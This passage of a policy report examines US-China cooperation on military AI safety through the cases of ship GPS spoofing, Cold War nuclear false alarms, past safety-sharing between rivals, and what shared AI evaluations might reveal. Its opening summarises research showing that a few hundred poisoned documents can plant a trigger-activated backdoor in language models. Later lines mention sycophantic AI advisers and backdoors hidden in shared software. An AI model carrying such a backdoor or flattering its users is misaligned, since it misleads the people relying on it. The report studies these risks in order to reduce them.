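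Planted faults are hard to find because the model behaves normally until it meets a particular trigger. Ordinary accuracy tests would miss such a fault unless a tester happened to include the trigger. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 planted documents were enough to create one in language models of very different sizes. The fault was mild, since the trigger only made the models produce gibberish. But the larger models weren't protected by having learned from far more text, which made the planted documents a much smaller share of the total.

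### False positions at sea

The best field evidence of spoofing comes from merchant ships. Large ships must broadcast their identity and position through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), and they normally get the position from GPS. Civilian GPS signals usually have no encryption or proof of origin, so a stronger counterfeit signal can make a ship's receiver calculate a false position. The ship then broadcasts that position over AIS.

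Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, looked for spoofing in AIS ship-tracking data from more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025. They first flagged ships that seemed to do something impossible for at least half an hour, such as travelling faster than 60 knots, crossing land or jumping more than five kilometres from their expected course. They then looked for places where many ships did this together, because an outside signal affects every receiver in range, while a faulty transponder or a captain who falsifies his own position affects only one ship.

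The search found 17,936 episodes on 2,663 ships and 31 geographic clusters, at least 22 of which had strong evidence of spoofing. The typical cluster included ships from 30 flag states, so it is very unlikely that the captains were coordinating a deception. In 22 busy ports with no reported spoofing, the method typically flagged fewer than one ship in 1,000. The true amount of spoofing is probably higher, because the method excludes short episodes and small displacements.

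One cluster was in the Red Sea, where the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in May 2025 after a spoofing incident and stayed stuck for more than five weeks. The same false pattern had appeared there in January. Another cluster was in the Strait of Hormuz, more than a year before the 2026 war with Iran. In September 2026, the Joint Maritime Information Center's *Update 099 to JMIC Advisory Note* (2026) still reported recurring interference with satellite navigation in the Gulf, along with three attacks on ships in the strait within four days. *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (Harding, 2026) reported that by November, jamming near the strait was targeting the navigation systems of up to 1,000 ships a day. That figure is for jamming, so it shouldn't be added to the count of spoofed ships.

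GPS interference also occurs outside war zones. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) describes a January 2026 incident involving seven ships approaching Long Beach. In October the British government advised the whole maritime sector to plan for disruption and practise using alternatives (Yachting Monthly, *MCA tells maritime sector to plan for life without GPS*, 2026).

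AIS data can't show who sent the false signals or why. Raymaker and colleagues suggest that some of the false positions near Gaza were a side effect of air defence. This uncertainty matters for military software that uses AIS to spot unusual ship movements. If someone forged an American destroyer's position to place it inside Chinese waters, Chinese software might flag an intrusion. A Chinese officer could not tell from the track alone whether the ship was there, the US Navy had faked the position, or a third party had faked it to provoke a confrontation.

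The false tracks can also do harm later. The episodes in the study total more than 31,000 hours of impossible movement, all now stored in archives. A model trained on the uncleaned archives to recognise normal ship behaviour may classify spoofed tracks as normal.

### The nuclear false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

The most serious false alarms on record came from conventional computers, before militaries used learned models to detect threats. They are still relevant because people caught the errors by noticing details that software might now remove.

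On 9 November 1979, engineers were testing new software at the headquarters of NORAD, the American and Canadian command that warns of missile attack. The test simulated a third world war on a backup system, with hundreds of artificial launch messages, according to the U.S. Space Force's *721st MSG*. The simulated data somehow reached the live displays, which showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching, although the sensors had detected no launches. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that NORAD officers thought almost from the start that the warning was very probably false.

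Four months later, NORAD's commander admitted in a letter that investigators couldn't reproduce the exact failure and that he didn't know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it (Hartinger, 1980). NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for tests, but the request was turned down for lack of money.

The next serious error came at about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980. A display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers, showed two missiles coming from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews started their engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and the Pentagon's command centre received a different warning. A faulty 46-cent chip had caused the false warnings by randomly inserting the digit 2 into messages that should have contained only zeros.

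Hart and Goldwater identify three clues that convinced the command posts within minutes that the alert was false: no satellite or radar had detected a launch, the numbers didn't follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different things. The error recurred on 6 June, while engineers were trying to reproduce it.

Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary, wrote in his memoirs that the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was a minute from phoning President Jimmy Carter about a reported attack by 2,200 missiles when an aide told him that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dated the incident to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980.

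The Soviet case is less well documented and depends heavily on one man's recollections. On 26 September 1983, a new satellite system indicated to the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. The usual explanation is that sunlight on high clouds registered as rocket flames. WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77* (2017) recounts that Petrov expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles and didn't fully trust the new system. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that ground radar showed nothing unusual. That was weak evidence at first, because the radars could detect missiles only later in their flight. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* reports that Petrov decided the alarm was false in less than five minutes, but an alert had already gone automatically to the general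 staff.

| False alarm | What the screens showed | What gave the error away | Would an automated summary have kept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | A mass attack | The sensors had detected no launches | Only if it listed sensors that saw nothing |
| June 1980 | Missile numbers that kept changing | Silent sensors, an illogical pattern and disagreement between command posts | Probably not, if it merged the reports into one figure |
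| September 1983 | Five missiles | Too few for a first strike, from a system too new to trust | The number, yes; the doubts about the system, probably not |

A summary normally describes what the sensors reported, so one such as "Multiple missile launches detected" would have left out the strongest clue in both American cases, which was something the sensors had not reported. It would also have left out the source of the figures, which mattered in June 1980 because the false ones came over the link from NORAD and not directly from the sensors.

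Good software could also have exposed these errors faster than people did. After June 1980, NORAD added programs that checked whether its outgoing messages matched the incoming data, and an alarm that sounded whenever it transmitted a report of attacking missiles. Software that always listed which sensors should have detected an attack, and which did, would have preserved the main clue in both American cases. Designers would have to require this list explicitly, because software rewarded for short, confident summaries would tend to omit it.

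People disagreed about how reassuring these episodes were. Defence Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that false alarms would happen again but that "human safeguards" would stop anything irreversible. Hart and Goldwater agreed that the United States had not come close to nuclear war, but wondered whether the same officers could have recognised a real attack that followed bad data. The political scientist Scott Sagan later argued that the outcome might have been worse if relations had been tenser, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time. Sagan's argument seems stronger, because all the American errors occurred on days when nobody expected an attack. GAO, the auditor of the US Congress, told legislators in 1985 that the errors had continued.

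Moscow saw the American fault as a threat to itself too. After newspapers reported the November 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote secretly to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Washington's reply called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable", partly because American officials suspected that Moscow wanted to exploit the incident. Seven months later, when reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see an American alert and start one of their own, an official answered, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do".

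### What an alarm means when attacks are rare

A warning system that seems reliable can still produce mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare. Suppose a system detects 99% of real attacks and has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm on any day, or about one false alarm every 2.7 years. If the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, then over a million days the system would produce about 1,000 false alarms and one correct alarm, so only about 0.1% of alarms would mean an attack.

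The same alarm is much more likely to signal a real attack during a crisis. The last column of the table adds a second, independent sensor of the same quality that has had time to detect an attack but has reported nothing.

| Chance of an attack that day | Chance of an attack after an alarm | Same, if the second sensor reports nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 0.1% |
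| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 9% |

On the worst day in the table, a silent sensor reduces the chance of an attack from 91% to 9%. A summary that mentioned the alarm but not the silent sensor could therefore make an attack seem very likely when the alarm is probably an error.

Hart and Goldwater report that in 1979 and the first half of 1980, American officers held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings and changes to the sensors, and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Four alarms led to the next level, a threat assessment conference, and none led to the final level, which would have included the president. Four in 547 days is about 0.7% a day, seven times the rate in the imaginary example. One of the four followed a real launch of Soviet missiles in a training exercise. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) counts a fifth, on 6 June, but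 a White House memo from that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), says that officers kept it below that level.

The example assumes that false alarms happen at random, but someone who fakes an attack can choose when to do it. Suppose a third party learns how to trigger the alarm and waits for a crisis in which the chance of an attack is 1 in 100 a day. If its efforts raise the daily chance of a false alarm to 5%, the chance that an alarm reflects a real attack falls to about 17%. Officers who don't know about the third party will still think it is 91%.

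### Whether the tests can be kept apart

By the test for shared harm, two nuclear rivals should both want to prevent false alarms and third-party forgeries in their warning systems, while keeping the ability to fool each other's battlefield sensors. They can cooperate on warning systems without giving up that ability only if tests for those systems don't also make battlefield sensors harder to fool.

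A warning centre's data handling is the easiest part to test separately. GAO judged that the failures of November 1979 and June 1980 were preventable, but that radars could again report false launches because no system can cover every exception. A test could check whether simulated data can reach a live display, whether outgoing messages match what the sensors sent, and whether a summary names the sensors that detected nothing. The public record of June 1980 would make a good test case because it reveals nothing about the sensors now in use. These checks would also help a battlefield headquarters reject a planted message, but a competent army could devise them on its own, as it could sycophancy tests.

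Tests with natural events are also fairly specific to nuclear warning. Recordings of sunlit clouds, meteors and falling rocket bodies would help a satellite that looks for the heat of large missiles, but would be of little use for software that looks for tanks. Scoring the test is difficult because a system that never warned of anything would have no false alarms, so the test must also include real launches. Neither government would want its rival to see the results for real launches, because they would show which ones its own satellites miss.

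It looks impossible to separate nuclear from conventional uses of defences against altered images. A program that finds vehicles from the air has the same weaknesses whether it is looking for supply trucks or mobile nuclear missile launchers, so a defence that works for one will probably work for the other. Even for nuclear launchers, the two sides don't share an interest in better detection, because the launchers' owner wants to hide them.

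Forged navigation signals are a harder case for cooperation. A ship's receiver gets the same forged signal whether a militant group or a rival navy sent it, so adding proof of origin to civilian signals would protect merchant ships from both. But a state that uses false signals to mislead enemy drones would lose that defence against any drone that relies on civilian signals, and it may value the defence more than the safety of other countries' shipping.

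Detecting the interference from outside avoids some of this conflict, because it doesn't make anybody's receiver harder to fool. Raymaker and colleagues found their clusters in a commercial data feed, and they also found two of them, in the Gulf of Mexico and near Copenhagen, in free public data. China and the United States could run the same analysis on the same data without describing any military sensor. The analysis wouldn't identify the forger, and it would miss a forgery that affected only one ship. But if it showed dozens of merchant ships reporting impossible positions near the supposed destroyer, both navies would have a reason to send an aircraft to look before they responded.

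## Past cases of rivals sharing safety technology and crisis channels

Rivals have helped each other avoid accidents before, mostly accidents involving nuclear weapons and warships. The United States told the Soviet Union about locks for nuclear weapons, agreed with it on rules for ships that meet at sea, and let Soviet scientists measure an American nuclear explosion. In the 1990s, American and Chinese weapons scientists visited each other's laboratories. Each case shows what a government was willing to tell a rival, what it withheld and why.

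Many of these steps are confidence-building measures. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, describes these as voluntary and non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate, which may reduce the risk of inadvertent or accidental escalation. She says they differ from arms control because they don't restrain either side's technology, change the balance of power or include any means of enforcement. Kühn and Williams (2024), in *Behavioral Arms Control and East Asia*, likewise want the United States and China to focus on actions that can lead to escalation rather than on the weapons each side has.

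Ashford (2021), in *Build cooperation cycles not security spirals*, traces cooperation of this kind to the crises over Berlin and Cuba, after which Washington and Moscow set up a direct link between the White House and the Kremlin. Such a link lets a government explain a fault after it has caused trouble. Sharing a safety device might prevent the trouble, but the rival may also learn something about the giver's weapons.

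### Locks on nuclear weapons

The United States wanted coded locks, called permissive action links, on its nuclear weapons because it kept many of them in Europe, some on allied aircraft. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* records President John F. Kennedy's decision in June 1962 to buy the locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held the weapons.

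Six months later John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech at an arms-control conference in Ann Arbor, Michigan. He wanted Soviet officials to hear about them and consider adopting similar ones. Some accounts say the United States also offered Moscow the technology itself, while others describe only the speech and private conversations between scientists. Kennedy's memorandum doesn't settle the matter, because it is about NATO's weapons. The cautious reading is that the Americans shared the idea and the reasons for it but withheld the circuits, the codes and the way the lock connected to the rest of the weapon.

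Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, explains in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) why this was possible. Rivals can pass on a simple safety technology in conversation, because a competent engineer who hears the idea can work out the rest. For a complex one, scientists have to teach each other in person, and they need enough trust to do that without giving away secrets.

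The United States had little reason to want Soviet weapons unlocked, since no American war plan depended on a Soviet colonel firing a missile without orders. G in the test for shared harm was therefore close to zero. The speech also reassured Moscow about American and West German officers, so it was useful even if the Soviet Union never built a lock. Soviet leaders had always worried about whether their own army would obey the party.

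The Soviet Union developed its own locks and other controls, but nobody has shown that it did so because of the speech.

The Clinton administration, however, declined to share the technology with China in the early 1990s for fear of revealing too much about American weapons, according to a 2007 *New York Times* report by David Sanger and William Broad. By the time of that refusal, the basic idea had been public for thirty years. What remained to share was the engineering, and designers had built the newer locks deep into the warhead. Washington presumably wanted to prevent an unauthorised Chinese launch as much as it had a Soviet one, so the shared interest alone wasn't enough to make it share the technology.

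### Rules for warships that meet at sea

In the 1960s, American and Soviet ships followed each other closely, aimed guns at each other and sometimes collided. The American destroyer *Walker* scraped against Soviet warships on two consecutive days in May 1967. Both navies disliked the risk, and in May 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea agreement.

Under the agreement, captains must keep clear of the other side's formations, must not simulate attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at its ships, and must use agreed signals to show what they are about to do. Each side also warns the other, usually three to five days ahead, of activities that could endanger ships or aircraft. Officers from the two navies meet every year to review incidents.

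Neither navy had to reveal how its ships or weapons worked. The agreement didn't limit where fleets could go, and it largely excluded submerged submarines. The Soviet side had wanted fixed minimum distances between ships but dropped that demand to get a deal. The agreement is binding, so it doesn't quite fit Lonergan's definition of a confidence-building measure, although Ashford and most other writers count it as one.

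Sean Lynn-Jones, in *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985), credited the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement with making serious incidents less common. The two navies kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when many other contacts stopped. But the agreement covered how ships should pass each other and didn't settle where they could sail. In February 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea. Moscow said the Americans needed permission to sail through its territorial waters, and Washington said they didn't.

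That disagreement is much more serious between the United States and China. War on the Rocks points out that China may regard an incident in the Taiwan Strait or the South China Sea as occurring in its own waters, while the United States would treat it as a challenge to freedom of navigation. The two sides would therefore disagree from the start about who caused it.

### Measuring each other's explosions

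In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The US Senate had still not approved the treaty in the 1980s, partly because Americans disagreed about whether they could measure Soviet tests accurately enough. The Soviet Union preferred to measure tests with distant earthquake sensors, while the Reagan administration preferred CORRTEX, a method that needs a cable in the ground close to the bomb.

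When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up. Instruments at the surface send electrical pulses down the cable and time the echoes from the crushed end, which shows how far the shock has travelled at each moment. For explosions in the same rock, both the distance and the time grow roughly with the cube root of the yield. If one shock travels 10 metres in a thousandth of a second, the shock from a bomb eight times as powerful will travel 20 metres in two thousandths. Scientists can work out the yield by comparing the measured curve of distance against time with curves from explosions of known yield.

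The two countries tried the methods together in the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists measured an American test in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and American scientists measured a Soviet test at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 14 September. Each country showed the other its test site, its drilling methods and the size of one explosion, but not the bomb. A cable so near the bomb might pick up other signals, so the rules that followed allowed the host to block all signals except those needed to calculate the yield.

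Washington took part to prove that its preferred method worked, and Moscow took part to make progress towards a complete ban on testing and to show that earthquake sensors were good enough. They could agree on an experiment that would provide evidence about both methods without agreeing on which was better. In 1990 they signed new verification rules, and the treaty finally entered into force that December.

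The experiment also brought together people who had spent their careers designing weapons against each other. After the Soviet Union collapsed, some of the same American and Russian laboratories worked together to secure nuclear material. This fits Ding's argument about complex technologies, since guarding and counting tonnes of plutonium takes much more practical knowledge than fitting a lock.

### American and Chinese weapons laboratories

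From the mid-1990s, the American weapons laboratories Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia held exchanges with the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons, and other Chinese institutes. They discussed how to guard and account for nuclear material, control exports and verify a test ban, but weapons design was off limits. In July 1998 they demonstrated equipment for protecting nuclear material at an institute in Beijing.

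China could learn better methods of securing its nuclear material, and the United States could learn something about a very secretive weapons programme while making theft less likely. Both sides also had to prepare for the test ban treaty they signed in 1996.

The exchanges stopped during the political dispute that followed. A committee of the US Congress under Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American warhead designs and published its findings in May 1999, the same month that American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Investigators thought the most serious alleged theft, involving the W88 warhead, had probably happened before the laboratory programme began, but the committee still regarded scientific visits as an opportunity for spies. A group of scholars at Stanford University disputed much of the committee's evidence.

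American officials could no longer defend the exchanges, whether or not anything had leaked through them. A technical programme can end because of suspicions about something else, even if it follows its own rules. Any exchange on military AI would face this danger, since American companies and officials already accuse Chinese firms of copying American models.

Contact on nuclear security later resumed. Thorpe, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, describes an unofficial dialogue that has involved several meetings since 2018 and continued while official channels were down. His organisation helps run the dialogue, so he is not a neutral judge of its value. But it suggests that specialists can keep talking when their governments won't, provided they stay on a subject as uncontroversial as keeping uranium away from terrorists.

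### Calls that went unanswered

The hotline between Washington and Moscow proved useful in June 1967, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. After Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, American aircraft carriers in the Mediterranean sent planes towards it. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the planes were only going to investigate. Johnson gave up very little by sending the message, and it prevented an obvious misreading of the flights.

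American attempts to reach Beijing in a crisis have gone much worse. Elmgren and Koh report in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that calls on the hotline between the capitals went unanswered after the embassy bombing in 1999, and again in 2001, when an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan Island. A separate link between the defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice for a call, which is too slow for an emergency like the Soviet false alarm of 1983, which Stanislav Petrov had to judge in less than five minutes.

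In February 2023, hours after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, who declined. China's defence ministry later said that the Americans had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. A faster line wouldn't have helped, because the ministry had evidently received the request and decided to refuse it.

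Refusing calls may make some sense for China. American officials and analysts report that their Chinese counterparts compare crisis channels to a seat belt that encourages a reckless driver to speed. In their view, the United States will send more planes near China's coast if it knows it can always explain an incident. This is the risk-compensation objection again, and it implies that China refuses calls partly to keep the Americans nervous. Refusal is also an easy way to show anger without using force.

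Regular meetings have worked somewhat better than emergency calls. In 1998 the American and Chinese defence ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. At first it had no rules of behaviour like those in the Soviet agreement, but the two sides added some in 2014 and 2015. Chinese officers have often used the meetings to object to American surveillance near China, while the Americans wanted to discuss how pilots and captains behave. China cancelled the talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They were still suspended during the balloon incident and resumed in April 2024.

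### A standing dialogue on AI incidents

The maritime talks are nevertheless the main model for a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. Godek and Elmgren argue in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* that the two countries can sustain a dialogue when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both see practical or strategic value in it. Under their proposal, the countries would agree on definitions of AI risks and incidents, routinely exchange information, set up procedures for notifying each other of incidents, and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups on military and non-military matters, with technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry. The existing defence channels would handle military AI in the physical world, including incidents such as a drone colliding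 with a ship.

Elmgren and Koh described the notification part in more detail in an earlier IAPS article. They proposed putting it in civilian agencies because military channels are especially likely to close when relations worsen. The US State Department and China's foreign ministry could run it, with help from the agencies that understand AI. They also proposed that both sides use it regularly for minor matters, so that staff are used to it when something serious happens. By September 2026 the two governments had agreed to create a channel for AI incidents but hadn't published any rules for it.

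The proposed scope leaves some gaps. Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident as a discrete event that endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. Gradual deterioration in a model's performance wouldn't qualify, nor would a sycophantic AI adviser that slowly convinces a leader he will win a war, so those faults would have to be left to the wider dialogue. Elmgren and Koh would also keep clearly hostile acts by a state and arguments about blame out of the channel. That makes sense once everyone knows who was responsible. But in the first hour after a false missile track appears, when a call would be most useful, nobody may know whether the cause is a fault, a third party or the rival. The rule therefore needs to let a government report an event before it knows the cause.

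Running the channel through civilian agencies also has a drawback. A foreign ministry may answer more reliably than a defence ministry, but the officer who sees the false track on his screen works for the military. Unless the message reaches him within minutes, he will get the explanation only after he has acted.

### Which conditions matter

Writers who apply these cases to AI usually recommend a narrow scope. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want the new government talks to stay a modest exchange of technical practices, without negotiations over export controls or access to American models. A narrow scope may be good advice, but it can't explain why some past cases succeeded, because the ones that failed were also narrow.

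| Case | Narrow scope | Possible without revealing a design | Giver benefits even if the rival does nothing in return | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of nuclear locks, to the Soviet Union | Yes | Yes | Yes | Soviet Union built locks, perhaps independently |
| Engineering of nuclear locks, to China | Yes | No | Yes | United States refused |
| Incidents at Sea | Yes | Yes | No | Still in force with Russia |
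| Joint Verification Experiment | Yes | Yes | No | Treaty entered into force |
| US-China laboratory exchanges | Yes | Yes | Partly | Ended in 1999 |
| US-China maritime talks | Yes | Yes | No | Interrupted from 2022 to 2024 |
| US-China hotlines | Yes | Yes | No | Calls failed in several crises |

The two attempts to share nuclear lock technology are the most useful comparison because the technology and the danger were similar. The United States shared what it could explain without revealing the design and refused to share the rest. But being able to protect a design isn't enough for cooperation to work, since a hotline reveals no design and still fails if nobody answers.

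The cases also differ in whether a government can take the help back. China could cancel the maritime talks to punish the United States, and Congress could make the laboratory exchanges impossible. But once Soviet engineers had heard the idea in McNaughton's speech, they could use it however bad relations became. A published method for testing software has the same advantage, whereas an AI hotline depends on goodwill that a crisis is likely to destroy. Governments still need channels, because they can't use a test to explain a particular incident, but they shouldn't expect channels to be more reliable than published methods.

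The list of cases is also biased towards success. CNAS (2024) found that successful confidence-building measures have been rare in practice, and people write more books about treaties than about failed proposals. To see how this could mislead, suppose that rivals attempted 40 safety agreements and ten succeeded. Eight of the ten successes were narrow in scope, but so were 24 of the 30 failures. A historian who studied only the successes would find that 80% were narrow and recommend a narrow scope. Yet eight of the 32 narrow attempts and two of the eight broad ones succeeded, a rate of 25% for both.

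The Chinese cases partly correct for this because most of them went badly. They also support the more pessimistic explanation that the rival matters more than the method. CFR's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* argues that China has long refused substantive arms control with the United States and has a poor record of keeping its commitments. If so, cooperation should start with steps that don't depend on China keeping a promise, such as a better test for false alarms, which China would have its own reasons to use.

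### How AI differs from locks and warships

The physics of an underground explosion didn't change while the two sides argued from 1974 to 1990 over how to measure one, but AI models may be obsolete before diplomats have agreed on a definition. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, considers this obstacle real but overstated. It argues that the pace that matters is how fast militaries can absorb AI, which takes them years. That seems right for nuclear command, where changes are slow and expensive, but less convincing for headquarters software, given how quickly Maven has spread.

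An agreement's wording may matter as much as the speed of change. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea and flew in front of it. According to War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident*, this would have violated the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement if the drone had had a crew, because the text defines aircraft as manned. If the drafters had described the dangerous behaviour without specifying who was on board, the agreement would have covered a machine they did not foresee. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement on the same model, as a forum for sharing information about military systems that use machine learning. The new agreement's drafters could avoid the old mistake by referring to what a system does, such as firing without an order, rather than to the technique it uses.

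A second difference is that much of the expertise on advanced AI is now in private firms. The scientists who lowered cables into the ground in 1988 worked for their governments, which could both order the experiment and understand the results. Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends that the US government work closely with these firms, partly to avoid revealing commercial or military secrets by accident, while remembering that they have interests of their own. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the same problem inside both governments, where authority and knowledge of how to test models are often held by different people.

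CFR reports that at the 2024 Geneva talks, the Americans sent technical experts to explain the greatest shared risks, while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about restrictions on AI chips. MacCarthy and Schonander therefore want both delegations to pair senior officials with specialists. AI's commercial origins may help in one respect, because companies have already published some of their standards and testing practices. Perry World House observes that an agreement can refer to those more easily than to a classified programme.

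The hardest difference to overcome is that safety and performance overlap in AI. A lock doesn't improve a bomb's accuracy or yield, though a government that trusts its locks may be willing to station weapons closer to the enemy. With AI, the same change often improves both. For example, a classifier that stops mistaking airliners for bombers has also become better at finding bombers. In *MAD problem*, Ding notes that data used to monitor AI safety is hard to distinguish from information that matters for developing AI.

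Some AI safety ideas still resemble the lock that McNaughton described. For example, a competent engineer who is told that the summary should list every sensor that should have seen the attack and didn't could build that feature without seeing anyone else's radar. A method for training a classifier to resist deception is closer to what the United States refused to give China, because its value would lie mainly in details that would work just as well in a missile.

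## What a rival could learn from shared evaluation methods

The United States told the Soviet Union why nuclear weapons need coded locks, but it later refused to give China the engineering. Governments could be similarly selective in sharing evaluation methods, which are repeatable ways of testing an AI system with scenarios or data, a procedure and a scoring rule. American testers could explain how they check whether an AI adviser flatters its user without revealing how often their own adviser does it. A Chinese reader might still learn something about the software from the explanation, and some tests are useless without details of the system they examine.

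Governments have reasons to hide almost everything that shared evaluation methods could reveal. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) says that states may want to conceal the tasks, data, models and evaluation standards they use in diplomacy, intelligence and security. Even friendly governments hesitate to share detailed methods. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), about the British and American government institutes that test advanced AI, warns that these details could leak and help malicious users draw dangerous abilities out of a model.

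### Ten parts of an evaluation

The table divides an evaluation into ten parts and ranks them by how much each would usually reveal about a military system.

| Part | Example | What a rival could infer |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | What counts as a "false alarm" | Priorities, and how the owner interprets its promises |
| Failure categories | "Mistakes a satellite launch for an attack" | Priorities, and perhaps a past accident if an entry is oddly specific |
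| Written procedures | Ask each question 100 times, with and without the user's opinion | How thorough the testing is, and which conditions nobody tests |
| Test software | A program that sends questions and records answers | Very little if it works with any model, but data formats and connections if engineers built it for one system |
| Fictional scenarios | An invented country's fleet leaves port | Which crises worry the owner, and real plans if the disguise is thin |
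| Scoring rules | A missed attack costs 99 times as much as a false alarm | Doctrine, especially which errors the owner would rather make |
| Pass thresholds | Decoys may fool the system at most 5% of the time | Roughly how capable the system is, and how much error the owner tolerates |
| Results | Scores for each type of weather and decoy | Capability, and the exact conditions in which the system is weak |
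| Real test data | Recorded radar echoes of a rival's missiles | What the sensors can detect, and what the owner has collected about the rival |
| Access to the model | The rival submits its own inputs and sees the answers | Weaknesses that even the owner hasn't found |

The order is approximate. An overall score for a commercial chatbot reveals much less than a scenario copied from a real war plan.

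Definitions are the safest part of an evaluation method to share, but governments can still misunderstand them. Kimmel, a former US diplomat, notes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that when Xi Jinping calls for "secure and controllable" AI, he may mean protecting Chinese technology from foreign threats as well as protecting users.

Scoring rules are more revealing than they look. Suppose a warning system loses M points for missing an attack and F points for a false alarm, and it thinks the chance of an attack is q. Staying silent costs q × M on average, and raising the alarm costs (1 − q) × F. The system therefore scores best by raising the alarm whenever

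q > F / (F + M)

If the weight on a missed attack (M) is 99 and the weight on a false alarm (F) is 1, the warning system should raise the alarm whenever it estimates the probability of an attack at above 1%. A rival that learned these weights would know that the owner wants to be warned of even very doubtful attacks, and that a fairly poor forgery of an attack might trigger a warning.

Pieces of information that seem harmless separately can also reveal something sensitive when combined. Suppose a test has 100 real launches and 100 harmless events, and a system earns one point for each launch it detects and loses five for each false alarm. A total of 70 could mean 95 detections and five false alarms, or 70 detections and none. If an official also announces that there were four false alarms, a rival can work out that the system detected 90 launches and missed ten. PLA officers evidently understand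 this kind of problem, since a paramilitary colleague stopped a soldier from typing his unit's fitness standards into a chatbot.

Even mentioning a test can give a rival information. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) examines what experts can discuss in unofficial dialogues without spreading AI capabilities or revealing how advanced their country's AI is. If a developer has started testing for a dangerous ability, listeners may conclude that its models are close to having it. Some testing advice applies only to very capable models, so anyone who offers it implies that they have one. These inferences can be wrong but still influence a rival's plans. A rival that learns of a weakness can target it, and one that becomes more certain about what it faces may act more boldly.

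### The safest areas for cooperation

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes four risks of cooperation. Joint research might advance AI capabilities, including harmful ones, everywhere. It might help a rival catch up with the leader. It might expose other national secrets, such as the layout of a power grid that researchers need to study to estimate the danger from AI hackers. It might also give a rival a chance to do direct harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

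They then assess four areas of work against these risks.

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
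| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification means checking a claim, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model. It suits cooperation between rivals because it usually doesn't improve the model, and the two sides can agree in advance on what they will check. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other's aircraft fly overhead with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. But designing a checking device may require knowledge of secret hardware, and a partner could build in a way to fake compliance. Developing the device in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws would make compliance harder to fake.

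Protocols are written procedures and best practices, including common definitions of an AI incident. They have the lowest risk ratings because they mostly record what both sides already know, and neither side needs access to the other's systems to write them. The main risk is political, since governments and companies sometimes use international standards to favour themselves.

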